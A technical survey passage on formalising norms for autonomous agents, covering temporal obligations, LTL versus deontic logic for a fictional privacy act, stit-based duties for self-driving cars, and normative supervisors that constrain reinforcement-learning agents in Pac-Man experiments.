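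Some specification formats still let a designer omit the deadline. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) gives each obligation a start time and a deadline, as when a doctor must sign a report within 12 hours of a patient's discharge. A designer can leave either one undefined, but not both, so an obligation can start on Monday and never fall due.

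A duty with a deadline may or may not continue after the deadline passes. Under the definition by Alechina, Logan and Dastani, a duty ends just after someone obeys or violates it. That works for delivering a wedding cake, which is of no use after the party, but a customer who misses an invoice deadline still owes the money. Governatori and colleagues handle the invoice with three defeasible rules. The first starts a duty to pay when the invoice arrives, with no end date. The second ends the duty just after payment, and the third registers a violation if the duty is still in force on day 31. A customer who pays on day 20 no longer has the duty on day 21, but one who never pays is in violation on day 31 and still has to pay.

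The consequences of missing a deadline vary as well. The late payer must also pay a fine, the bank simply blocks the overdrawn account, and the late baker may lose the right to payment. The duty to "delete the record within 30 days" should continue after the deadline, like the duty to pay the invoice, because otherwise the pharmacy agent could escape it by waiting until day 31.

### A privacy act in four formulas

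Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, questions whether LTL can represent norms at all. His test case is a fictional Privacy Act:

1. Nobody may collect personal information unless a court order authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

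The Act defines the two kinds of information so that they don't overlap. Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both kinds at once and then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of personal information but doesn't permit it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed without hesitation.

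Let A be "the organisation collects personal information", B "it destroys that information", C "a court order authorises the collection" and D "it collects medical information". Governatori writes a ban on A as G¬A, "A never happens". He treats permission as the absence of a ban, so "A is permitted" becomes ¬G¬A, which is equivalent to FA, "A eventually happens".

Section 2 needs a way to say that the ban is in force and the organisation breaks it. But G¬A ∧ A is a contradiction, because G¬A already implies that A is false now. Governatori gets around this with a temporal version of the compensation operator ⊗. ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens, or if A happens at some moment and B happens then or later. The Act becomes four formulas:

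- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B). Without a court order, the organisation doesn't collect personal information, or else it destroys it.
- N2: C → FA. With a court order, it may collect personal information.
- N3: G¬A → G¬D. If the first ban applies, so does the ban on collecting medical information.
- N4: FA → FD. If it may collect personal information, it may collect medical information.

In this run, A and D hold at the first moment and B at the second, while C never holds. N1 is true because B follows A. N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 is true because A happens, which makes G¬A false, and N4 is true because A and D happen. A model checker would report that the organisation had complied. N3 fails especially badly as a formalisation because breaking the first ban removes the second.

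### Three formulas in reply

In *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) blame the translation for treating "permitted" as "will eventually happen". As a result, under N2, an organisation that obtains a court order and decides not to use it fails to comply, and under N4, one that lawfully collects personal information must collect medical information too.

They propose describing the conduct directly, with one formula for each verdict:

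| Verdict | Formula | On the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)) | False: A and D happen without C |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D) | False: D happens without C |
| Violating | F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB))) | True: D happens without C |

Every run satisfies exactly one of these. A run is violating if the organisation ever collects medical information without an order, or collects personal information without an order and never destroys it. Any other run is weakly compliant if the organisation collects personal information without an order, and fully compliant if it doesn't. The example run is violating, as the lawyers said.

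The formulas still need a deadline for the repair. Because FB allows destruction at any later time, nobody can tell from a finite log that an organisation has failed to destroy the information. Alechina and colleagues note that a real rule would set a limit, such as the next moment, which would turn FB into XB. They add that "not read until destroyed" would represent section 2 better than B does, because the excuse requires that nobody accesses the information before it is destroyed.

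### Classifying runs and reasoning about rules

Governatori had already conceded that his example defeats only one translation into LTL. He also allowed that someone could sort the runs first and derive formulas from them. He considered this useless because people would have to work out which norms apply and which runs break them, and verifying the system against formulas derived from its own runs would always succeed.

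The first half of this objection is correct. Section 3 mentions permission to collect personal information, but the three formulas mention only a court order, because somebody has already worked out that the two are equivalent. The second half doesn't apply to these formulas. They come from the Act, not from the runs of a particular system, so a checker can apply them to an organisation it has not checked before and may well find a violation.

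Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, partly agree with both sides. They prove that no LTL operator can represent obligation. Suppose a formula φ represented "the agent must delete the record" and were true on exactly the runs that comply with that duty. Then ¬φ should represent "the agent need not delete the record". Nobody can violate a permission, so every run complies with it, and ¬φ should be true even on runs where φ is true. That is impossible if at least one run complies with the duty. An LTL formula can still describe the compliant runs, which is all that Alechina and colleagues claim to do.

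Neufeld and colleagues also automate much of the work that Governatori left to people. Their program checks every combination of the relevant facts, using a prover for defeasible deontic logic, which handles exceptions and priorities, to find the duties in each. If a combination breaks a duty, the program adds an LTL formula requiring that the agent never enter it. With n facts there are 2ⁿ combinations, but the program needs to examine them only once.

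This step loses information about repairs. A formula for full compliance is the same with or without the repair duty, because the repair duty never applies on a run without breaches. A formula for weak compliance usually makes the original duty redundant. For gentle murder, the first formula reduces to "never kill" and the second to "kill only gently", which allows killing. A monitor can avoid the problem by giving each run one of three verdicts. But a planner that accepts any run outside the violating class will treat illegal collection followed by destruction as no worse than collecting nothing.

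### Adding a second ground for permission

Suppose the legislature amends section 1 so that a person's consent, E, also permits collecting their personal information. The text of section 3 stays the same, but consent now lifts the ban on collecting medical information too.

The amendment requires replacing C with C ∨ E throughout the three formulas. If an editor changes only the parts about personal information, an organisation with consent but no court order will still be in violation when it collects medical information, although the amended Act permits it. Governatori's version needs changes only to N1 and N2, because N3 and N4 refer to the status of A and not to court orders. Only the other three formulas give the right verdict, but they lose the Act's structure, which his preserve. Defeasible rules can preserve the structure and give the right verdict. The amendment adds one rule, E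 ⇒P A, ranked above the ban, and the rule that makes one permission depend on the other needs no change.

An LTL user can define an atom "authorised" as C ∨ E and use it throughout, so that the amendment changes only one line. This is good practice, but the definition has to include every ground for permission and every exception to it. If a later section requires a parent's agreement for a child's consent to count, and another lets courts waive that requirement, someone must combine all these rules into one condition.

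Governatori suspects that the problem extends beyond LTL, and says that SDL has the same paradox. If a repair makes a breach "somehow legal", the breach occurs in at least one legal state, so any logic that defines permission as truth in at least one legal state will count it as permitted. Separate classes for full and weak compliance prevent this, provided that the logic defines permission using only the full-compliance class.

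### Logics with both kinds of operator

A different approach keeps obligation and time as separate parts of one logic. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) does this in DeoTEL, which extends the logic behind answer set programming. The paper's main device is a "repeater", an atom that carries a duty from one moment to the next until a stopping condition holds or another rule cancels it.

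For a maintenance obligation, the repeater produces a new duty at every moment, so a program can count separate breaches. For an achievement obligation, it produces a single duty, and only when the agent does what is required or the deadline arrives. Soldà and colleagues chose this over the simpler method of putting a temporal formula inside O to avoid a temporal form of Ross's paradox, in which a duty to pay by January would imply a duty to pay by February, another by March, and so on. A program that counted fulfilled duties would then count one payment many times.

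Pandemic rules illustrate the logic. Someone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until a negative test. If they are already in quarantine when they test positive, they must report their quarantine before the negative test. While they are breaking quarantine, they must not report being in it. If someone starts in quarantine, puts off the report, and is out at a café when the negative test arrives, they have both a duty to report being in quarantine and a duty not to at that moment.

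DeoTEL tolerates this conflict as long as the model records whether the person reports, because that record shows which duty they have violated. Other rules can impose a fine for leaving quarantine, cancel the duties when the lockdown ends, or allow an exception in an emergency.

Reasoning in the full logic takes a lot of computation, but a restricted version that covers ordinary planning problems can be translated into LTL at a manageable size. Soldà and colleagues left the implementation to future work. Designers may also have trouble with their treatment of "or", which makes O(p ∨ q) equivalent to Op ∨ Oq to avoid Ross's paradox. "Notify the customer by phone or letter" then means that phoning is obligatory or writing is obligatory, but the pharmacy probably meant to let the agent choose.

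*Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) models duties in the situation calculus, a language for describing how actions change the world. In this model, a duty continues through later situations until something explicitly stops it, as the pharmacy's duty to delete a record should.

Researchers have also begun to write requirements for AI systems in combined logics. Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, specify properties such as fairness and explainability and apply their logic to loan prediction and to COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. *Formal Raising* (2026) builds on the general idea and applies ethical verification throughout a system's development.

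*A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) covers research that uses people's financial data to study their mental health. It draws its norms from an ethics review, a data protection assessment and the EU AI Act, writes them with deontic and temporal operators, and compiles them into logical constraints. The compilation deserves the same scrutiny as Governatori's four formulas, because a norm compiled into a plain constraint may no longer include what to do after a breach.

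### Does time dissolve Chisholm's paradox?

Many contrary-to-duty rules describe a breach followed by a repair. This suggests that the contradiction in Chisholm's paradox arises only because SDL ignores time. Broersen (2006), in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, draws on the study of software agents to argue that obligations about temporal order are important, and applies a logic of deadlines to Chisholm's story.

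The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a solution that combines conditional obligation with dates. In its example, you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, but you break the promise. You will see her on Saturday in any case, and you ought to apologise then if you broke the promise and ought not to if you kept it.

On Monday you can still keep the promise, so deontic detachment applies and you ought not to apologise on Saturday. By Friday the breach is settled, so factual detachment applies and you ought to apologise. The two duties concern the same Saturday but hold on different days, so they do not contradict each other. The pragmatic oddity also disappears, because the duty to keep the promise and the duty to apologise for breaking it never hold at the same time.

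To derive the apology, a program also needs the premise that the rule "if you break the promise, apologise" still holds on Friday. This doesn't follow from the rule holding on Monday, so the specification has to carry the rule forward. DeoTEL's repeaters and the persistent duties of *Obligation-Producing Actions* are ways to do this.

The solution works for the pharmacy's breach notice, which is sent after the leak. But Chisholm's Jones still gets his advice too late, and the pharmacy can have the same problem. Suppose the pharmacy must deliver a parcel by Friday and must warn the customer on Thursday if it isn't going to. On Thursday the failure isn't settled, so no duty to warn follows. The designer can fix this by tying the warning to a fact known on Thursday, such as that the parcel hasn't left the warehouse, but this replaces the original rule.

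Other examples have no sequence of events. In Prakken and Sergot's cottage example, there is a dog, but the regulations also require that there be no dog, no warning sign if there is no dog, and a warning sign if there is a dog.

1. There ought to be no dog, so by deontic detachment there ought to be no sign.
2. The dog is there now, and nobody can change what is already the case, so the condition of the last rule is settled.
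3. By factual detachment, there ought to be a sign.

Both duties hold at the same moment, and dating every sentence doesn't help because they all get the same date. A designer could instead require the owner to put up a sign by tonight if there is a dog now. The encyclopedia rejects readings that spread the regulations over several dates, which seems right as an interpretation of the text. The change may still be acceptable for a program that acts in steps, since an owner needs some time to put up a sign.

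In the gentle murder case, the gentleness cannot come after the killing because it is a feature of the killing. DeoTEL can represent the case, but it doesn't use time to resolve it. At the moment of the killing, the logic derives both a ban on killing and a duty to kill. These don't contradict each other in DeoTEL because the killing takes place and clearly violates the ban. The program can record the breach, but the duty to kill remains among its conclusions.

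## Verifying what an agent ought to choose

Most of the duties so far concern how things ought to be. For example, "there ought to be no collision" leaves open who has to prevent one. A van can still hit a self-driving car that is waiting at a junction. To judge the car, a checker has to take into account which actions were open to the car and what each would have guaranteed.

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) distinguishes four statements about a car: it will change lanes, it can change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, and it ought to change lanes. A car that skids into the next lane changes lanes without seeing to it that it does. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has no operator for "sees to it that" or "ought".

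### Choices in a branching future

Stit logic, named after the phrase "seeing to it that", describes the future as a tree of moments. Each complete path through the tree is a history. An action available to an agent is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it. The formula [a stit: p], read "agent a sees to it that p", is true if p holds in every history that a's action leaves open. A stricter version, dstit ("d" for "deliberative"), also requires that p be false in some history through the same moment. An agent therefore can't deliberatively see to it that 2 + 2 = 4, because that is true in every history.

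Suppose a car is waiting to join a road as a van approaches. The car can wait or go, and the van can brake or keep going. This gives four histories, and a designer has assigned each a value:

| Car | Van | Collision? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Brakes | No | 5 |
| Waits | Keeps going | No | 5 |
| Goes | Brakes | No | 8 |
| Goes | Keeps going | Yes | 0 |

If we treat histories as worlds and apply Hansson's definition, it ought to be that the car goes, because it goes in the best history. But the car can't choose that history by choosing to go, because the outcome also depends on what the van's driver does.

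### The dominance ought

The philosopher John Horty's dominance act utilitarianism, set out in a 2001 book, defines what an agent ought to do by comparing its actions separately for each thing the other agents might do. One action is at least as good as another if, in every such case, each history it leaves open is worth at least as much as each history the other leaves open. The first action dominates the second if it is at least as good as the second but the second is not at least as good as it. An action is optimal if no available action dominates it. The formula O[a stit: p], read as "a ought to see to it that p", is true if every optimal action guarantees p.

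At the junction, going has a value of 8 if the van brakes and 0 if it doesn't, while waiting has a value of 5 either way. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal. Because going is optimal but doesn't guarantee that a collision is avoided, the car has no duty to see to it that there is no collision, although it ought to be that there is none.

Suppose the designer reduces the 8 to 4 but leaves the value of the collision unchanged. Waiting is then better whatever the van does, so it is the only optimal action, and the car ought to see to it that there is no collision.

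### What the logic found in a set of traffic rules

Intel's Mobileye division proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules intended to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) translates four of the six main RSS rules into Horty's logic and leaves out the other two as too vague, including "Be careful of areas with limited visibility".

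A first translation of the rule "Right-of-way is given, not taken" obliges each car to see to it that either it doesn't proceed or all the others have given way. A car skidding on a wet road can't help proceeding, so its duty becomes to make all the others give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace this with a duty to see to it that the car doesn't proceed if nobody has granted it right of way. But this formula has the same either-or structure, so the skidding car now has a duty to see to it that it has right of way.

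Another rule concerns drivers who wait too long for a perfect gap before changing lanes. The 2020 paper makes it a duty not to insist on waiting, so a car must sometimes move into an imperfect gap. The 2021 paper makes this a permission instead, which means the car may always wait.

The most serious finding concerns accidents between other cars. RSS makes a car responsible only for potential accidents between itself and another car. But a driver who keeps braking for no reason can cause the car behind to brake and a third car to hit it. Let c be such an accident. The derivation has four steps:

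1. [a dstit: c] means that the car brings about the accident although the accident was avoidable.
2. The car refrains from this if it deliberately sees to it that line 1 is false.
3. RSS allows the car to refrain from refraining, since the accident is not its concern.
4. In stit logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing, so RSS allows the car to bring about the accident.

The equivalence in line 4 holds because the car's action either brings about the accident or doesn't, and choosing an action that doesn't counts as refraining.

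This is a fair criticism of RSS, but the proof doesn't cover most of the careless driving that motivates it. In the formula, the car "brings about" an accident only if the accident happens in every history its action leaves open. Needless braking usually just makes an accident more likely, because the driver behind may still avoid a collision.

### Checking a highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas start from a finite diagram, because engineers don't usually draw infinite trees. Its states include "on the highway" and "collision", and its arrows show the car's actions, each with a numerical weight. Following the arrows from a state generates the tree of histories. A rule combines the weights along a run into one value. For example, if the weights are times to collision and the rule takes the smallest, the value of a run is the shortest time to collision along it.

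To decide whether the car has a given duty in a state, the program works in two stages:

1. For each available action, it computes the best and worst values of the runs that begin with that action. It discards an action if another action's worst value is higher than this one's best.
2. For each remaining action, it asks a standard model checker, nuXmv, whether every run that begins with the action satisfies the required property. The car has the duty if the answer is always yes.

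The amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the size of the diagram but exponentially with the length of the formula. The paper gives these bounds but no running times.

If the diagram has only one agent, the program treats other drivers' behavior as uncertainty about the result of the car's action, so it can miss a duty. Suppose that waiting is worth 5 and going is worth 4 if the van brakes, and that they are worth 1 and 0 if it doesn't. Waiting dominates because it is better in each case, but the program compares the ranges 1 to 5 and 0 to 4, which overlap, so it keeps both actions.

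A positive answer means that the car has a duty under the values, but the car may still violate it. A controller that always takes an optimal action fulfils all these duties by definition, so for such a controller the check tests its weights.

The case study uses a published controller for joining, following and leaving a highway. The model satisfied its three missions: the car could enter, could reach the exit within four steps, and had at least one future without a collision. But the car had no duty to avoid a collision, even at the next step, except in the state where it had safely given up entering. In every other state a reckless driver could hit it, so none of its actions guaranteed safety.

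The duty to avoid collisions failed verification even on the condition that no collision ever happens, although Hansson's definition makes O(A/A), "A is obligatory given A", true for every A. In Horty's logic, the condition limits which histories the program compares, but an optimal action must still guarantee the result in every history the action leaves open.

In the model, the car was permitted not to insist on a perfect gap, but only trivially. The car waited for right of way in every run from the relevant state, so it never counted as waiting deliberately.

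Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then changed the diagram so that a collision could happen only if the second driver was aggressive and the car refused to yield. When yielding had a high weight, the car had a duty to avoid a collision at the next step. With other weights, refusing to yield became optimal, and the car lost this duty and gained permission to drive aggressively. They also imagined the car as an ambulance that sometimes has to leave the highway early. When they made careful cruising the only optimal action, the ambulance lost its permission to leave early.

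### Adding probabilities and plans

Dominance does not depend on how likely the van is to brake. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) instead defines an optimal action as one with the highest expected value. With the original values at the junction and a van that brakes nine times in ten, going has an expected value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and waiting has a value of 5. The car therefore has a duty to go, even though there is a one-in-ten chance of a collision. The duty switches from waiting to going once the chance of braking exceeds 62.5%.

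Duties can also include probabilities. In one example, a drone carrying biohazardous material to a hospital ought to avoid a children's playground in at least 75% of possible runs. The drone loses a point at every location except the hospital, where it gains ten, and each move succeeds only 70% of the time. The playground carries the same penalty as any other location outside the hospital, so the designer has to state the duty to avoid it separately.

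The 2024 paper also defines duties over whole strategies. A pharmacy agent may have no single action today that guarantees delivery by Friday, since it could still neglect the parcel tomorrow. Under Horty's basic definition, the agent then has no duty today to see to it that the parcel arrives. It does have a strategic duty to do so if every optimal strategy delivers the parcel on time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas report that their checker handles models with tens of thousands of states. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) is related work on learned policies.

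### After a breach

*Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) gives the example of a cottage owner who can have no fence (value 9), a white fence (8) or a fence of another colour (7). In Horty's logic, as in Hansson's, the owner ought to have no fence but, given a fence, ought to have a white one. Both logics also make whatever is unavoidable obligatory, so in Horty's the ban on fences lapses if every available history contains one. Shea-Blymyer regards this as a flaw, since people can reason about norms they cannot meet.

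Two values, "good" and "bad", would not be enough to represent some combinations of duties. *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (van Berkel, 2023) discusses two people who ought to try to settle a quarrel. If both try, they ought to thank each other, and otherwise they ought to get help from friends. Assigning each whole history a value from 1 to 4 can represent all of these duties. With only 1 and 0, histories of both values must follow whether or not both people try, so that thanking can be better than not thanking and getting help better than not getting it. Trying then no longer dominates not trying, so the duty to try is lost.

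Designers who don't want to assign the values by hand can compute a ranking from the rules, as Claßen and Delgrande do in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*. Their rules apply to actions and to ways of performing them, such as "gently", which are hard to express in stit logic because it describes actions only by their results.

Take the pharmacy's rules "Do not send records to advertisers" and "If you send one, encrypt it", which have the same structure as gentle murder:

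1. Only sending nothing obeys both rules, so it gets rank 0.
2. The program keeps each rule whose condition is impossible to carry out while obeying both rules. Sending is impossible under the ban, so it keeps the encryption rule and drops the ban.
3. Sending an encrypted record obeys the remaining rule, so it gets rank 1.
4. The agent can send a record while obeying the encryption rule, so the program drops that rule too. Sending an unencrypted record gets rank 2.

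The program then adds a number to the planner's description of the world. Each action increases the number by its rank, and the planner looks for a plan that keeps the number low. An ordinary planner can do this without deontic reasoning. If the task requires sending a record, the planner will encrypt it, and the number will still reflect the breach.

Adding ranks makes the planner treat two encrypted records as exactly as bad as one unencrypted record, but the rules imply only that an unencrypted record is worse than an encrypted one. In Chisholm's example, telling the neighbours and then helping has rank 0, helping without telling and doing neither both have rank 1, and telling without helping has rank 2. If Jones couldn't tell them because his phone was dead, he would therefore have no reason to prefer helping to staying at home, although the first rule is that he ought to help.

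Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge another unwanted result. If eating with one's hands is banned except when eating pizza, their ranking implies that one ought not to eat pizza, just as a single Hansson ranking does for asparagus.

### Duties that depend on belief

A planner can apply a rule only if it knows whether the rule's condition holds. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) introduced a logic in which norms can depend on what an agent believes. ("Doxastic" means "concerning belief".) The logic distinguishes "do not move right if you believe there is a cyclist there" from "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". A car with no belief either way may move right under the first rule but not under the second.

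In the main example, a car correctly believes that an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind. It ought to move right for the vehicle, and the penalty for breaking this norm is 1. It must not move right if a cyclist is there, and the penalty for breaking that norm is 2. The car doesn't know whether a cyclist is there.

| Decision | Cost without a cyclist | Cost with a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
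| Move right | 0 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 |

Engesser and Ciabattoni have the agent choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, so the car stays. If there is no cyclist, staying is the wrong decision given the facts. The same rule would make the car at the junction wait, whereas dominance permitted it to wait or go and maximising expected value required it to go.

The two perspectives agree if the norms depend only on the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are true. The designer can rewrite the first norm as "move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist", and the second as "do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist". The uncertain car then stays where it is, without penalty from either perspective.

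When every norm has this form, a program can quickly translate the decision into weighted MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying certain formulas while minimizing the total weight of the others that are violated. Efficient MaxSAT solvers exist, but Engesser and Ciabattoni have yet to implement the translation and test how well it scales.

Under the rewritten norms, a car can block an ambulance beside an empty cycle lane without committing a breach, and a car that never looks to its right can never have a duty to move. The logic can oblige an agent to act but not to hold a belief, so the designer should add a duty to look whenever the car has no belief about the cyclist.

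### Unwanted duties and missing options

In Horty's logic, an agent has a duty to bring about whatever all its optimal actions guarantee, whether or not the designer cared about it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a car that ought to stay behind a slower one because overtaking is risky. If staying in its lane also happens to keep the motor's energy use within some limit, the car has a duty to keep within that limit. A checker can prove this duty as rigorously as the duty not to overtake.

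What an agent ought to do depends on which actions are available as well as on their values. Suppose the car at the junction has a duty to wait, because going is worth only 4 even if the van brakes. If the designer adds a side road worth 6 whatever the van does, the car ought to take the side road instead.

Omitting an action from the model can also remove a duty the agent should have. Under one translation of the RSS rule against hitting the car in front, the duty ceases to hold when a collision is inevitable. If the designer forgets to include braking, a collision may be inevitable in the model even though a real car could easily avoid it. The checker will then correctly report that the modelled car has no duty to avoid the collision.

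It is therefore safer to take the intended duties from the law or another source outside the model, and to use the checker to test whether the model produces them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do this with the highway controller, stating the duties they expect and changing the model where a check fails. A designer can also repeat each check with slightly different values. If a small change removes the duty to avoid a collision, somebody has to justify the original value.

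## Norms for agents trained by reinforcement learning

The methods in the previous section rely on a description of what each action leads to, but many agents learn to behave without one. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and learns which actions bring the most reward. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less. After each step, the agent moves its estimate a little toward the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state. Once the estimates settle, the agent's policy is to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

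Subtracting a fixed penalty whenever the agent does something forbidden, the obvious way to add a norm, deters the agent only if the penalty exceeds what it gains from the breach. If the pharmacy agent loses 20 points for passing a record to an advertiser and gains 30 from the sale that follows, it will learn to pass on records. Setting a high enough penalty requires knowing the largest reward that a breach could bring. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, considers multiplying the reward by zero after a breach instead, and finds two faults. A step that would have lost the agent 10 points now loses it none, so a breach can leave it better off, and a second breach makes things no worse than the first.

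The designer also has to decide which actions to penalise. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a car that must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. To penalise the right actions, the designer has to know that turning right counts as proceeding, that the permission overrides the ban, and what counts as unsafe, such as moving within a metre of another object. A list of penalties contains only the results of this reasoning, so if one rule changes, the designer has to work out the list again and retrain the agent.

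### A prover between the agent and its actions

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a separate program, the normative supervisor, which reasons in defeasible deontic logic. They test it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man moves through a maze eating food pellets while two ghosts wander at random. Touching a ghost normally loses the game, but after Pac-Man eats a "power pellet" the ghosts become scared, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids him to eat ghosts.

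Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3) and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, at (2,5). The supervisor works as follows:

1. It translates the state into facts: the two positions, and that the ghost is scared.
2. It adds constitutive norms, which define what counts as what. A ghost within one step of the cell north of Pac-Man counts as being in range to the north, since it could enter that cell as Pac-Man does. Going north with a scared ghost in range counts as eating it.
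3. It adds the ban on eating ghosts and passes the whole theory to SPINdle, a theorem prover for this logic.
4. SPINdle derives that going north is forbidden, so the supervisor removes that move from the list.
5. The policy chooses the remaining move with the highest Q.

The rules are separate from the policy, so a designer can change them without retraining it. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues again present this combination of explicit rules and a previously learned policy as a way to make an agent's ethical reasoning transparent.

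Sometimes no move is compliant, as when two scared ghosts trap Pac-Man in a corridor. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each move, it assumes that the move is obligatory, runs the prover again, and computes a score, which is the number of rules that apply minus the number that the assumption defeats. It passes the moves with the highest score to the policy. Each rule counts once, so a designer who writes one norm as two rules gives it twice the weight. The supervisor also records every violation with the state of the game, so the designer can see where compliance was impossible.

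Neufeld and colleagues ran 100 games in each condition, all with a policy that had learned to hunt scared ghosts:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| No eating ghosts | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No eating the blue ghost | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| No eating the blue ghost, and no entering dangerous places | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

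The vegan norm, which forbids eating ghosts, lowered Pac-Man's score by about 292 points a game. The unsupervised agent had earned about 340 points a game from eating ghosts, so the supervisor removed little besides those points.

The last row shows how the reports help. Some violations happened because Pac-Man ate a power pellet and a ghost in the same move. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked, so the ban didn't apply. Neufeld and colleagues found four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply and added a norm against entering them when a ghost was near.

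A hundred games are too few to show that violations have stopped. Hatschka and colleagues replaced SPINdle with an answer set solver and compared the two versions over 1,000 games. Vegan Pac-Man ate about 43 ghosts with the original supervisor and 31 with theirs. Their version also ran faster, averaging 6.7 seconds instead of 10.1. When only eating the blue ghost was forbidden, their version ate fewer blue ghosts but won fewer games, probably because it made Pac-Man prefer losing to eating one.

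### Using the supervisor during training

A filter checks only the agent's next action. Neufeld compares this to telling a car that a road is private only when it reaches the gate, so that it has to turn back when it could have taken another route from the start. Neufeld therefore also runs the supervisor during training. The agent may take any action, but if the prover derives that the action is forbidden, the agent receives a penalty, which is recorded separately from the task reward. The agent learns two estimates for each action, one for the task and one for violations.

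Neufeld calls a policy "ethical" if no other policy does better on the violation account from any state, and "ethical-optimal" if it also does best on the task among the ethical policies. An ethical policy therefore breaks as few norms as possible, with later violations counting for less, but it may still break some.

Because the accounts are separate, the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are ethical. Replacing a penalty of 1 with a penalty of 50 multiplies every policy's violation total by 50, so the policies stay in the same order. The designer can therefore choose any penalty size, but only if the agent also keeps the accounts separate when it acts. One of Neufeld's two methods does so by finding the actions with the best violation estimate and choosing among them by reward. The other multiplies the violation account by a weight and adds it to the reward account, so the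 weight again determines how much reward offsets a violation. A suitable weight exists, but the designer has to find it.

The first experiment used a grid of five by three cells with one ghost. Neufeld replaced the ban on eating ghosts with a duty to be benevolent, plus rules by which eating a person is not benevolent and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. After 9,000 training games, 1,000 test games gave these results:

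| Trained with norms? | Filtered during play? | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| No | Yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0.000 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

Both methods of combining the accounts produced the same policy. Here the filter alone reduced the score to almost nothing, because the agent had learned to rely on eating the ghost and the filter kept blocking it. Training alone preserved the score, but a sixth of the violations remained. With both the filter and training, the agent scored slightly higher than the one with no norms. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost and retrained the agent, it went back to eating ghosts exactly as often as the agent without norms.

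In a larger maze, an agent cannot store a separate estimate for every state, so it estimates Q from a few features, such as how many ghosts are nearby. This caused two failures. Under the method that gives violations priority, Pac-Man learned to stay in his starting position, where he could not break the norm. And when Neufeld permitted eating the blue ghost but not the orange one, the agent trained with the summed accounts ignored the permission because its features did not distinguish the ghosts by colour. With a separate feature for each ghost, it ate an average of 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. A correct rule book is therefore not enough if the learner cannot represent a distinction that the rules make.

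### Repairs and values

The penalties also work badly for duties that arise after a breach. Suppose the pharmacy agent must delete a record and, if it doesn't, must encrypt it. At each step it can delete, encrypt or wait. Since it can do only one of these, the supervisor treats the duty to delete as a ban on the other two. That ban follows from a strict rule, so it defeats the duty to encrypt, and the agent receives the same penalty for encrypting as for waiting. Neufeld acknowledges this problem and suggests graded penalties. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts a technique from safe reinforcement learning so that the agent minimises penalties for violations. The paper applies this technique to contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and duties that extend over time.

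*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) gives the supervisor a different reasoner, a solver for deontic answer set programming. The solver lists the obligations and prohibitions that each available action would violate, and the agent receives only the actions with the fewest violations. For example, if encrypting violates one duty and waiting violates two, waiting is excluded. When several actions tie and all of them violate some norm, a ranking of the values behind the norms breaks the tie.

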